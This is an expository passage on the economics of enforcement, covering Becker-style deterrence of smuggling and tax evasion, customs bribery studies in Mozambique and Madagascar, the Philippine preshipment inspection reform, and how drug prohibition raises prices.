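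Suppose 10,000 one-unit shipments arrive each year, and each inspection costs 20 and always reveals smuggled goods.

| Share inspected | Yearly cost of inspections | Fine needed | Average loss per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 50 | 17.2 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 17.2 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 17,100 | 17.2 |

With a tenth as many inspections, each capture has to cost the smuggler ten times as much. The smuggler can lose the goods only once, so the whole increase has to come from the fine, which rises from 50 to 1,600.

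A risk-neutral smuggler is indifferent between the three rows, but the government saves money by moving down the table. If smugglers dislike risk, the case for rare detection is even stronger, because a small chance of ruin deters them more than frequent small losses with the same average. Becker's formula then favours a p close to zero and an enormous fine. However, the first cut in inspections saves 18,000 and the second only 1,800, so a government can get most of the saving without pushing p close to zero or making the fine enormous.

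### What limits the fine

Many smugglers could not pay 17,100. If a courier owns only 500, any larger fine has the same effect as a fine of 500, and keeping the average loss at 17.2 requires inspecting at least 2.8% of shipments. At that inspection rate, a fine of 500 also deters richer smugglers, so there is little reason to charge them more. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) found that the best fine may well be lower than most people's wealth. Smugglers' inability to pay is a bigger problem when detection is very rare, as it was for American cigarette smugglers around 1980.

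Prison can punish people who have no money, but it is expensive, and it deters impatient people less because most of the suffering comes later.

Officers also make mistakes, and honest importers sometimes misclassify goods by mistake. Suppose one inspection in a hundred wrongly finds an honest importer guilty. Honest importers then lose an average of about 0.17 per shipment in every row of the table. But an importer wrongly found guilty loses 172 in the first row and more than 17,000 in the last, on goods that cost 100. Honest traders who could not survive such a loss may leave the business. Ruining the guilty also does harm. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, quotes Adam Smith's complaint that penalties for evasion often bankrupt people whose capital would otherwise have benefited the community.

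Judges, juries and officials may refuse to impose a punishment they consider excessive. English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but courts seldom carried it out. If a tenfold increase in the fine makes officials twenty times less likely to impose it, the expected fine falls by half. A larger fine also raises the bribe a smuggler would pay an officer to ignore the crime.

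Finally, lesser offences need lighter penalties, so that offenders still have something to lose by committing worse ones. If undeclared handbags and undeclared guns both carry the maximum penalty, someone already smuggling handbags risks no extra punishment by adding guns. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. Becker replies that this holds only when the government cannot change the probability of conviction. When it can choose both the probability and the punishment, more harmful offences often justify raising both. In American data on seven serious crimes, the conviction rate and the average prison term were both higher for the worse crimes.

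### Does certainty deter more than severity?

Many judges believe that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the size of the punishment does. Becker cites two 1960s studies, one by Smigel and one by Ehrlich, that compared crime across American states. They found that states with a higher chance of conviction or heavier punishments had less crime, and that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect.

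In Becker's theory, this implies that criminals enjoy risk, since a risk-neutral criminal would respond equally to a 10% rise in p and a 10% rise in F. For smugglers, confiscation is a simpler explanation. In the first row of the table, raising p by 10% adds 1.7 to the average loss, while raising the fine by 10% adds only 0.5.

The state comparisons are weak evidence, though. Becker acknowledges large errors in the conviction rates, which are convictions divided by the estimated number of offences. A state that records crimes more thoroughly will appear to have both more crime and a lower conviction rate, even if conviction deters nobody. The effect of severity is no easier to study, because governments often toughen penalties where crime is already high. This could explain why Thursby and Thursby found that harsher state penalties were associated with more cigarette smuggling.

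Income tax offers some indirect evidence that the certainty of detection deters evasion. Slemrod and Yitzhaki (1999), in *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration*, put the American audit rate at about 1.5% and the usual penalty at about 20% of the evaded tax. If audits were the only risk, someone who evaded a dollar would pay back less than two cents on average. Yet Americans paid about 83% of the income tax they owed. One reason is that employers report wages to the government, so it is almost certain to discover wages that workers don't declare. Customs services can similarly check importers' declarations against independent sources, such as banks' payment records and the exporting country's declarations.

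Conscience and exaggerated fears of an audit may also keep people honest. Deterrence depends on the probability of detection that people perceive, which governments try to influence. Slemrod (2018), in *Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, cites a study showing that the American government issues more press releases about tax enforcement than usual in the weeks before returns are due. Nobody has yet shown that the timing makes a difference.

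### A fine on hidden value or on evaded tax

In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to income tax. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide. Each hidden dollar saves the tax rate t if nobody finds it, and costs a penalty θ, which replaces the tax, if somebody does. Hiding income therefore pays on average when

t > pθ

A risk-averse taxpayer will hide at least a little whenever this condition holds, but will stop at the point where hiding more feels too risky.

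Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that many countries base the fine on the evaded tax, not on the hidden income. If the taxpayer has to pay the evaded tax plus a fine of f times that tax, the condition becomes t > p(1 + f)t, or

p(1 + f) < 1

The tax rate drops out, because raising it increases the reward and the penalty in the same proportion.

The same reasoning applies to an importer who understates the value of a shipment by 100. In the table, the detection probability is 20%, and the penalties include the unpaid duty.

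| Tariff | Duty saved if undetected | Average gain if the penalty is 100 | Average gain if the penalty is six times the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | −5 | −3 |
| 30% | 30 | +10 | −6 |

Doubling the tariff makes evasion profitable if the penalty is based on hidden value. If the penalty is instead a high enough multiple of the duty, the importer loses on average at any tariff. A penalty of only four times the duty would be too low, and the importer would gain on average at any tariff.

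Borck (2004), in *Income Tax Evasion and the Penalty Structure*, found that evasion is higher and revenue lower when the fine depends on evaded tax. This does not contradict the example if both fines use the same percentage. With a 15% tariff, a 100% fine on 100 of hidden value is 100, but a 100% fine on the evaded duty is only 15.

Yitzhaki's version also implies that a higher tax should reduce evasion, because it leaves people poorer and so should make most of them more cautious. Fisman and Wei found the opposite in China's imports, probably because a smuggler's other costs do not grow with the tariff. Hiding a shipment or losing the goods costs about the same whether the tariff is 10% or 40%, so a higher tariff makes these costs smaller relative to the reward.

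If p is constant, a risk-neutral importer should either hide everything or hide nothing. In practice, hiding more of a shipment's value makes detection more likely. Suppose the probability of detection equals the hidden share of the value, and the penalty is twice the evaded duty. The importer then does best by hiding a quarter of the value and breaks even by hiding half. This may be one reason importers often declare a low price rather than an absurdly low one.

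Importers can also respond to enforcement by spending more on concealment. *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025) models a taxpayer who tries to hide income and a tax agency that tries to find it. When both make the effort and the government maximises its expected net revenue, that revenue depends neither on the size of the fine nor on how effective audits are. This theoretical result depends on specific assumptions, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher fine will always bring in more money.

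### Why fixed fines favour large shipments

A fixed fine per offence matters less as the shipment grows. Suppose p is 10%, and compare a fixed fine of 5,000 with a fine of half the cost of the goods.

| Units in the shipment | Fixed fine per unit | Break-even price with the fixed fine | Break-even price with the proportional fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 172.2 | 122.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 122.2 | 122.2 |
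| 1,000 | 5 | 117.2 | 122.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 116.7 | 122.2 |

The fixed fine is severe for a smuggler with ten units but almost irrelevant to one with 10,000, so smugglers gain by combining their loads. Even for large loads, the break-even price does not fall below 116.7, because confiscation takes the whole cargo and therefore works like a proportional fine.

American penalties for cigarette smuggling include both fines with a fixed maximum and fines that grow with the load. The maximum federal fine of $250,000 comes to $25 a pack for a van carrying 10,000 packs, but only 50 cents a pack for a truck carrying 500,000. New York's civil penalty is up to $600 a carton, or about $60 a pack, whatever the size of the load. A proportional fine can still fail to deter large shipments if the smuggler cannot pay it, or if large smugglers are better at avoiding capture than small ones.

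The method of smuggling matters as well as the amount. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that when different methods of evasion carry the same penalty, people choose the ones that are hardest to detect. If officers catch 20% of false prices but only 5% of false origins, a false origin would need four times the penalty to carry the same expected penalty.

### How Philippine importers changed routes

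In 1990 the Philippines extended customs inspections to more low-value shipments, and many importers switched to another kind of shipment. The government paid private firms to check the value and tariff classification of goods before they left the exporting country. At first, shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large shipments into smaller ones or understated their value. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November, both times without warning.

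Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, could measure the effect because the inspections then covered only goods from nine Asian economies, including Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, which left goods from everywhere else as a comparison group. Yang compared the six months before the changes with the fifteen months from December 1990 to February 1992, and calculated how much more import patterns changed for the nine economies than for the others.

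Shipments declared at $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points as a share of imports from the inspected countries, relative to the comparison group. But shipments to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Factories in these zones could import materials without paying duty or undergoing the inspection, and some goods leaked from the zones into the domestic market. The use of all exempt routes, counting these two and shipments below $500, rose by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3. This estimate is too imprecise to show that evasion increased, but it gives no sign of a decrease.

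Stricter enforcement can increase smuggling if the alternative route is expensive to set up but cheap to use. In Yang's model, an importer who would owe T in tariffs and smuggles a share s of the goods gains

Ts − as² − K

where K is the fixed cost of using a route and a determines how quickly the other costs rise with the smuggled share. The best share is T/(2a), and the gain from it is T²/(4a) − K.

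Suppose T is 100. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and an a of 100, so the importer would smuggle half of the goods and gain 25. Using a processing zone has a fixed cost of 20 and an a of 62.5, so the importer would smuggle 80% of the goods but gain only 20 after the fixed cost. The importer therefore splits shipments. If the government then doubles a for splitting to 200, splitting yields only 12.5, so the importer moves to the zone and smuggles 80% of the goods instead of 50%. A smaller importer who would owe only 50 cannot recover the zone's fixed cost, so it keeps splitting shipments and smuggles 12.5% of its goods instead of 25%.

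The model therefore predicts more switching for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, and Yang found this pattern. For a product with a typical import volume, such as paper, a tariff 10 percentage points higher was associated with an additional 1.6% of imports shifting to the zones. Importers who only wanted to avoid inspection delays would have had no reason to respond to the tariff. Some of the shift may still have been legal, since a factory that moved into a zone could import its own materials duty-free.

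Yang estimates that the reform cost the Philippine government $36.8 million over the fifteen months. The reform brought in $21.9 million in additional duties and saved $2.7 million in fees on shipments that no longer needed inspection. But the government lost $33.3 million in duties through the zones and spent $28 million on the new inspections.

The inspections cost more than the duties they recovered, so they would have been a poor investment even without the zones. Each inspection cost at least $225, but at the average tariff of 17.8%, the duty on a $500 shipment was only $89. A shipment had to be worth at least $1,264 for the duty to cover the inspection fee. The original exemption for small shipments therefore made sense, although importers abused it. Inspecting a sample of small shipments and checking what happened to goods in the zones might have recovered more at a lower cost.

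### Targeted and random inspection

Customs services cannot open every shipment, so many sort declarations by risk. They may release some immediately, check the documents for others and physically inspect the rest. Signs of risk include a high tariff, an unusually low price and a newly registered importer.

Suppose customs can inspect 500 of 10,000 shipments. One thousand look risky, and 200 of these have false declarations. The other 9,000 look safe, but 90 of them also have false declarations. Inspecting 500 shipments at random would find about 15 false declarations, while inspecting 500 of those that look risky would find about 100. Most honest importers would then have no delay.

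This advantage shrinks once smugglers learn the rule. They can send harmless shipments through different ports and brokers, under different descriptions, and see which ones officers open. Smugglers did not need to test for the Philippine exemption, because the government published the limit. They can also buy an established company with a clean record, or use legal trade to hide illegal goods.

If 100 of the 200 smugglers make their shipments look safe, targeted inspections find only about 56 false declarations. The share of inspections that find something falls from 20% to 11%. Customs officials could easily mistake this drop for successful deterrence, even though the number of false declarations has not changed.

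Random inspections of safe-looking shipments can reveal the mistake, but moving 100 inspections to them from risky shipments initially means catching about 20 fewer smugglers in the risky group and only one more in the safe-looking group. After smugglers have switched, the 100 random inspections would find about two false declarations instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Customs would have to combine several years of results, or inspect many more shipments, to notice the change.

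Smugglers cannot avoid a truly random inspection by changing how a shipment looks, but they can treat the expected losses as a business cost. If customs inspects 5% of shipments and the fine is 50, the smuggler in the earlier example breaks even at a price gap of only 13.2. Someone who sends hundreds of shipments a year can predict the losses fairly accurately and budget for them.

Combining targeted and random inspections is therefore usually better than using either alone. Most inspections should go to the riskiest shipments, and a smaller random sample should cover everything else, including goods and companies with special exemptions. Customs can also make targeting harder to exploit by using signs of risk that are difficult to fake. Yang suggests, for example, that officials estimate a firm's size from its tax and employment records and investigate if it seems to import too little for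 its size.

Random inspections are also important if customs uses machine learning to choose which shipments to inspect. The model learns only from shipments that officers have opened. If officers open only the shipments it flags, new data will keep coming from the same kinds of shipments, and the model may continue to rate a new smuggling route as safe.

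## Keeping customs officers from selling passage

Inspections only work if officers report what they find. A bribed officer can open a container, see that the declaration is false and approve it anyway. A *gatekeeper* is a person or system that decides what may pass at a legal crossing, and paying one is often cheaper than avoiding the crossing.

In the first break-even example, a smuggler needed a price gap of 22.2 to cover hiding the goods, confiscation and fines. Sequeira (2016) reports in *Corruption, trade costs, and gains from tariff liberalization* that importers at the port of Maputo in Mozambique who bribed officers to evade a tariff paid them on average about 7% of the duty they saved. At that rate, an importer evading a duty of 30 would pay a bribe of only 2.1, and could also use ordinary ships, roads and warehouses.

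### Collusion and extortion

*Corruption and firm behavior* (Sequeira and Djankov, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of bribe. A *collusive* bribe lowers the importer's costs, because the officer accepts a false declaration and the two share the duty the state loses. A *coercive* bribe, or extortion, raises the importer's costs, because the officer demands it for clearing goods that should have passed anyway. The officer can threaten a physical inspection that takes up to four days, or find fault with documents that are in order.

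Victims of extortion have a reason to complain. Collusion is harder to discover because both sides profit and both would be punished.

### The bargain

Suppose a false declaration would save an importer 10,000 in duty, and an officer who accepts it has a 2% chance of losing a job worth 50,000 in future pay. The officer's expected loss is 1,000, so any bribe between 1,000 and 10,000 leaves both better off. The table shows how this range changes, ignoring the importer's own risk of punishment.

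| Case | Least the officer will accept | Most the importer will pay | Room for a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Duty at stake grows tenfold | 1,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Job is worth twice as much | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance of dismissal rises to 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Job is worth twice as much and chance of dismissal is 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
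| Tariff falls by half | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

When the duty grows tenfold, the officer's expected loss stays the same, because it depends on the job and not on the cargo. Even certain dismissal would then cost the officer only 50,000, half of what the importer would pay. Dismissal alone cannot protect a crossing where an importer can save more on a single shipment than the officer's job is worth. The government would also need fines or prison, or a second officer whom the importer would have to bribe too.

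### Bribes at Maputo and Durban

Importers in Maputo and in Durban, South Africa, must use clearing agents, who handle the paperwork and pay any bribes. Sequeira and Djankov persuaded eight agents to record the bribes they paid on a random sample of 1,300 shipments. The agents paid a bribe on 53% of shipments in Maputo and about 35% in Durban, and the average bribe was three times as large in Maputo.

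In Maputo, most bribes went to customs officers, and the most common reason was tariff evasion. In Durban, agents submitted documents online without meeting customs officers, and bribes did not rise with the tariff. Port workers there instead demanded money by threatening to move cargo to expensive storage depots, often claiming that the port was congested.

Customs officers in Maputo extorted South African firms whose goods only passed through Mozambique. These firms owed no Mozambican tariff, but had to leave a refundable deposit based on what the tariff would have been. Officers could threaten to raise the deposit, so firms with highly taxed products were the most exposed. Many of these firms avoided the port. In areas where road transport to Maputo was 57% cheaper than to Durban, 46% of firms still used Durban. The detour cost three to four times as much as the average bribe, and Sequeira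 and Djankov attribute the firms' choice to fear of unpredictable demands. Firms whose products had low Mozambican tariffs were more willing to use Maputo, so a general dislike of the port would not explain the pattern.

Collusive bribes were surprisingly small. Sequeira and Djankov estimated them at 0.2% of the duty due, while Sequeira later estimated them at 7% of the duty saved. Agents said that a bribe usually let the importer hide about half of the shipment's quantity or value, so 7% of the duty saved is about 3.5% of the duty due. That is about 17 times the earlier estimate, and neither study explains the difference.

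By either estimate, importers kept nearly all the savings. Even a bribe equal to 7% of the savings could rise fourteenfold before evasion stopped being profitable. A reform that makes officers slightly more nervous will therefore probably raise the price of a bribe without ending the trade.

### What happened when the tariff disappeared

In 2008 Mozambique removed its tariffs on many South African goods, under a schedule agreed in the 1990s. Sequeira tracked more than 1,000 shipments between 2007 and 2013 through 15 randomly chosen clearing agents at Maputo and the land border. The share of shipments involving a bribe fell from 80% in 2007 to 26% in 2008 and 16% in 2011–12.

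Some of this fall could have had other causes, so Sequeira compared products that lost their tariff with products whose tariff did not change. The probability of a bribe fell by 30 to 43 percentage points more for the first group, depending on the statistical controls. Importers also began declaring much larger quantities of the products in this group, while South African exporters' records showed no matching increase. This suggests importers had been hiding goods that were already arriving.

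Officers partly replaced the lost income with extortion. The most common reason for a bribe changed from tariff evasion to congestion, with officers selling faster places in the queue. Among shipments that still involved a bribe, those whose tariff had been removed became much more likely to face a coercive one. But extortion was a poor substitute, since officers could already extort these importers before the change and had mostly preferred to sell them tariff evasion. Their total income from bribes fell to 46% of its 2007 level, and Sequeira estimates that the switch to other kinds of bribe offset less than a tenth of the decline in corruption.

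This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, since it comes from observed bribes and a comparison group. But Mozambique cut these tariffs to zero, which left no duty to evade. A smaller cut might leave most of the bargains intact, as in the last row of the table. The government also lost the duty that importers had still been paying on bribed shipments, which was about half the amount owed by the agents' rule of thumb.

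### Steered declarations in Madagascar

Many customs services try to prevent collusion by having a computer choose the inspector at random. This works because an importer must file a false declaration before knowing who will check it. Suppose a quarter of inspectors take bribes, the rest always catch the fraud, and the fine equals the duty of 10,000. The importer then saves 10,000 a quarter of the time and loses 10,000 the rest of the time, an average loss of 5,000 before any bribe. An importer who could choose the inspector would pick one who takes bribes, and the fraud would succeed every time.

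Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, looked for signs that importers' brokers were choosing their inspectors at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. The computer was supposed to send each declaration to the available inspector with the fewest declarations waiting. An inspector who handles 10% of all declarations should therefore handle about 10% of each broker's. The researchers simulated this process thousands of times and looked for brokers and inspectors who were paired far more often than chance would explain.

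These pairs handled about 10% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017. Their declarations carried higher taxes and looked riskier than average, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without this favourable treatment, the suspicious declarations would have brought in 26% more tax, and the port's total revenue would have been 3% higher.

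They did not observe any bribes, but the pattern remained after they checked several innocent explanations, such as familiarity between brokers and inspectors, heavy workloads and declarations filed at night. They believe brokers paid computer staff or the port manager to send declarations to the right inspector.

In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses. They would have been hard to identify from their results, because the most corrupt inspectors handled the most valuable declarations and so collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, even after a generous discount. A manager who rewarded inspectors for revenue would have rewarded some of the worst offenders.

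After seeing the early results, the head of customs punished some inspectors, suspended the head of the computer department and had an outside company, GasyNet, assign the declarations. The suspicious pairings almost vanished in November 2017 but returned about four months later. Computer staff had learned to switch off the message notifying GasyNet of a new declaration, and over the following year they kept about 7% of declarations out of the random draw. When one of these also went to a favoured inspector, the state lost more than half of the tax due.

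Declarations that GasyNet did assign at random showed no sign of special treatment, which makes corruption a much more convincing explanation for the earlier pattern. But outside assignment helped little in its first year. The estimated loss fell only from 3% to 2.6% of revenue, and tax receipts rose for a few months before falling back. Customs eventually stopped the manipulation with better computer systems. Comparing GasyNet's list with the list of cleared declarations was enough to expose it, so any customs office that uses random assignment should make this comparison daily.

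Random assignment is also weak if most inspectors are corrupt. In the example, once more than half of them will take bribes, fraud becomes profitable before subtracting the cost of the bribes. In a 2017 survey, only 23% of Madagascar's inspectors said their colleagues acted with integrity.

### Do bribes speed up bad systems?

Nathaniel Leff and Samuel Huntington argued in the 1960s that corruption can be useful, as did Francis Lui in 1985. Bribes may give badly motivated officials a reason to work, and let firms get around rules that would stop useful trade. If firms bid for a place in the queue, those that lose most from waiting will pay most and go first.

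The evidence from Maputo gives little support to the claim that bribes speed up clearance. In 2007, shipments with a bribe took an average of 2.6 days to clear, while those without one took 1.9. In later years, shipments with bribes cleared slightly faster, but Sequeira found no significant difference in any period. The comparison is imperfect because importers with faulty documents may both face longer delays and be more likely to pay bribes.

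The South African firms that avoided Maputo are better evidence. About three-quarters of those making the long detour were shipping perishable goods, and a similar share had urgent cargo. These firms should have gained the most from paying officers for faster clearance, but they paid far more to avoid Maputo. Officers who can sell faster clearance also have a reason to create delays.

Bribes bought faster clearance in Madagascar, but mainly for declarations that needed careful checking. The state lost revenue, and honest importers had to compete with firms that paid less tax.

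The argument is stronger for collusive bribes, which lower the cost of importing. Imports barely increased when Mozambique removed the tariffs, and Sequeira suggests that bribery had already made them cheap to avoid. But an officer who takes bribes to ignore a harmful tariff can also take them to let in dangerous products.

### Higher pay and rotation

Economists since Gary Becker and George Stigler in 1974 have recommended paying officials more, because officials with better-paid jobs have more to lose if they are fired. But higher pay deters bribery only if corrupt officers risk losing it. Inspectors at Toamasina, in Madagascar, earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times national income per person, and received 5–20% of the fines they imposed. Only 6% of inspectors surveyed across the country believed that unethical conduct led to punishment. Customs officers in Maputo were also among the best-paid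 public employees.

High pay did not stop bribery in either country, though it may have reduced it. Nobody compared these officers with similar ones on lower salaries. At Toamasina, the inspector with the largest losses cost the state $677,000 in a typical half-year. If that inspector received only 7% of that amount in bribes, the share Sequeira found in Mozambique, the total would be about $47,000, or more than four years' salary.

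Giving officers a share of fines has a similar weakness. If the fine in the bargaining example is 10,000 and the officer's share is 20%, the officer gives up 2,000 by staying silent and so wants a bribe of at least 3,000. But once caught, the importer faces both the duty and the fine, and would pay a bribe of up to 20,000.

Rotation is meant to prevent officers and importers from forming lasting relationships. The Madagascar study gives some reason to try it, because new inspectors were much less likely than established ones to handle suspicious declarations. In Maputo, however, officers could be moved after as little as six weeks, and Sequeira and Djankov suggest that this encouraged them to take as much as they could before they left. Bribery there also didn't depend on familiarity. In a sample of 94 shipments, fewer than 20% involved an official whom the agent dealt with often. The published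 tariff gave strangers an easy way to estimate what a bribe was worth. Neither study tested rotation directly, so its overall effect remains unknown.

### Private inspectors and better information

About 50 developing countries have hired private firms to inspect imports before they are shipped, as the Philippines did. The firm reports to the importing government, whose own officers usually still collect the duty. Senior officials can then compare the report with the duty paid, which raises the chance of catching a corrupt officer. Honest importers can also use the report to defend themselves against false accusations.

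Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, compared countries before and after they hired private firms to inspect imports before shipment, using programmes that began between 1980 and 2000. Import duties rose by 15–30% in the first five years, and the extra revenue was 2.6 times the programmes' cost. Countries chose when to start, so other reforms could have caused the increase. But their other tax revenues did not change much, and the result held within periods when the same people led the country, the finance ministry and customs.

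Some programmes failed, which the average does not show. Yang found that importers in the Philippines switched to uninspected routes under a programme that covered less than half of imports, whereas most programmes covered 80–90%. *Committing to civil service reform* found that private inspection works best where customs already performs fairly well, and that elsewhere it is more of a burden on the budget than a cure. An inspector's report of a false declaration is useless if the senior official who receives it shares in the bribes.

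Giving inspectors better information has the same limitation, because an inspector with a corrupt agreement already knows that the declaration is false. In a randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped to curb fraud, but corruption seemed to weaken the effect. According to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, inspectors who received detailed comments on risky declarations reported more fraud, but tax revenue changed little, especially on the declarations that should have yielded the most.

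Digital clearance can remove the private conversation in which an officer asks for a bribe. Durban's online system may explain why its customs officers took fewer bribes than Maputo's, though the ports also differed in management and job security. In Madagascar, however, the computer system gave people a reason to bribe its technicians. Moving a decision from an officer to a computer protects it from bribery only if someone independent checks who can change the computer's instructions.

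Direct observation may also help. When Sequeira sent observers to accompany clearing agents, the share of shipments on which the agents reported bribes was 10 to 20 percentage points lower. The observers thought their presence had prevented some payments, although agents may have paid some bribes out of sight. The effect seemed weaker for bribes that bought tariff evasion, where both sides stood to gain.

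According to a World Bank publication, campaigns against corruption among customs officers often lead to needlessly long checks and more extortion. Inspectors can improve their fraud statistics by pursuing firms without political connections, while well-connected firms keep their privileges.

### Capture at a higher level

An importer may do better by influencing the people who write the rules than by bribing inspectors. Suppose a firm imports 1,000 shipments a year and owes 10,000 in duty on each. Bribing inspectors would mean making 1,000 separate bargains, any of which could go wrong. A duty exemption would save the firm 10 million a year, and its declarations would all be true, so random inspections would find nothing wrong and the importing and exporting countries' records would match.

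Officers can also sell the use of an existing exemption. *Integrity in Customs* describes payments to officers who let traders sell goods domestically after importing them under duty-suspension schemes.

Economists have measured this kind of capture much less well than bribes to inspectors. The Madagascar study left out firms in a trusted-trader programme, whose goods received minimal checks, so it cannot show whether any of them had bought their way in. The best evidence is the resistance to reform. The World Bank account describes strikes, personal threats and intimidation by politically connected firms that had lost their special treatment. Nearly a third of the inspectors surveyed in Madagascar said traders regularly threatened them.

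Reformers therefore need ministers to protect them, as well as better procedures, but that protection is of little use if the ministers are selling exemptions. Simpler rules reduce what officials at every level can sell. If similar products carry the same tariff and few importers are exempt, inspectors have fewer false labels to approve and ministers have fewer favours to grant.

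## Judging what enforcement of a ban can achieve

Under a ban there is no duty for an official to waive, and every unit that crosses the boundary is leakage. Enforcement seldom stops this leakage entirely. It mainly raises the good's price, because sellers charge for the cost and danger of supplying it. How much a ban achieves depends on how far enforcement can raise the price and how much less people then buy. Most of the evidence comes from illegal drugs.

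### How a ban raises the price

Becker and colleagues put the expected cost of each unit that reaches a buyer at

(c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

This is the break-even condition again. Here c is the cost of supplying the good legally, and F now includes prison, expressed in money. The concealment cost is replaced by A, the seller's spending per unit on avoiding the police. Besides hiding places, A covers the cost of doing without courts and of using inefficient methods of production and transport that the police are less likely to notice.

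Suppose c is 100, A is 40, p is 20% and F is 100. The price is then 200, twice the legal cost. Of the extra 100, 40 pays for avoidance, 35 for replacing confiscated goods and 25 for punishment.

Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, give a similar breakdown for cocaine in the United States in 1990.

| Component | Share of retail price (%) |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33 |
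| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24 |
| Retail labour | 13 |
| Importing | 12 |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11 |
| Higher-level labour | about 3 |
| Money laundering | 2–4 |
| Packaging, processing and stocks | about 2 |
| Cocaine at the Colombian wholesale price | 1 |

More than half of the price was compensation for danger. The figure for violence comes from Washington, DC, in the late 1980s, when the market was near its peak, so it may be too high for other times and places. The markup for importing is also mostly payment for risk. A courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same route.

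Street dealers add more to the price of each gram than smugglers do, because they spread their risk over much less cocaine. In Caulkins and Reuter's example, a smuggler wants $5 million a year for the risk and moves 500 kilograms, which adds $10 to each gram. A street dealer wants $50,000 but sells only half a kilogram, which adds $100.

Border enforcement may have little effect on street prices. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the border and $500,000 on the street, and better enforcement raises the border price by half. If dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5%. But some of their costs, such as theft by employees, rise with the value of the drugs. If all their costs rose in proportion to that value, the street price would rise by 50%. Caulkins and Reuter consider the question open and suspect that the increase would be somewhere in between.

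### How large the markup is

Cocaine sold in the United States for about 262 times the price of the coca leaf needed to make it, and heroin for 844 times the price of the opium. Ratios like these led earlier researchers to conclude that prohibition made cocaine 10 to 40 times as expensive as it would be in a legal market, and heroin hundreds of times. In *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003), Miron compared these ratios with those for legal goods.

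| Product | Retail price as a multiple of the farm price |
|---|---|
| Heroin | 844 |
| Beer in a bar | 556 |
| Hot chocolate in a coffee bar | 441 |
| Cocaine | 262 |
| Espresso drink | 126–148 |
| Tobacco in cigarettes | 30 |
| Ground coffee from a shop | 3–3.5 |

If legal cocaine and heroin were sold like espresso, illegal cocaine would cost only about twice as much as legal cocaine, and illegal heroin about six times as much as legal heroin. If they were sold like ground coffee, the ratio for cocaine would be about 80. Miron prefers the espresso comparison because people buy illegal drugs in small, processed amounts. That choice is debatable, since the price of an espresso also covers the café and its staff.

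Miron's other method avoids this problem by using the price of legal cocaine, which American doctors use as a local anaesthetic. Legal cocaine costs about as much as street cocaine, but only one American company makes it, and European prices are 13–22% of the American price. After correcting for this monopoly, Miron estimates that street cocaine costs about four times what it would in a competitive legal market. A similar calculation for heroin gives a ratio of 19, but it uses the correction for cocaine and is less reliable. Miron's final ranges are 2–4 times for cocaine and 6–19 times for heroin.

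These estimates are lower than earlier ones partly because a ban also removes some costs. Miron estimates that taxes, regulation and advertising make up about half the price of a typical legal product, and illegal sellers avoid most of them.

A ban can also replace efficient producers with inefficient ones. Becker and colleagues point out that when the United States prohibited alcohol, most legal producers left the industry. The companies that replaced them were better at supplying hidden bars and at evading or bribing the police and courts. They were probably worse at making drinks cheaply, or they would have dominated the trade before the ban.

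### When enforcement enlarges the trade

A higher price reduces consumption, but it can also increase the total amount that buyers spend. The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. If ε is the elasticity, then for small changes

% change in sellers' revenue = (1 + ε) × % change in cost

With an elasticity of demand of −0.5, a 10% rise in cost cuts the quantity sold by about 5% and raises sellers' revenue by about 5%. Because competition holds sellers to a normal return, the extra revenue covers the costs and risks of supplying the drug. Enforcement therefore draws more labour, equipment and danger into the trade even as people use less of the drug. If the elasticity is −1.5, the same rise in cost lowers revenue by about 5%, and both drug use and the resources that go into the trade fall.

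Becker and colleagues acknowledge that there are no reliable estimates of the price elasticity of demand for drugs. Most studies put it between zero and −1, with −0.5 typical. People respond more to a lasting price rise than to a brief one, because fewer people become addicted when prices stay high.

Reducing consumption by one unit prevents the harm that unit would do to others, but the user loses its value, which is about equal to the price. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, the reduction also raises sellers' total costs by an amount equal to the price. Enforcing a ban is therefore worthwhile only if the harm to others from an extra unit is more than twice the price, even if policing costs nothing.

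### Taxing the good instead

Becker and colleagues argue that a government could reduce drug use as much as a ban does, but more cheaply, by legalising and taxing the drug. Suppose a drug costs 100 per unit to supply legally, people would buy 1,000 units at that price, and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5.

| Policy | Price | Units bought | Spent on supplying the drug | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
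| Legal and untaxed | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Ban that doubles sellers' costs | 200 | 707 | 141,400 | 0 |
| Legal, with a tax just under 100 | about 200 | about 707 | about 70,700 | about 70,700 |

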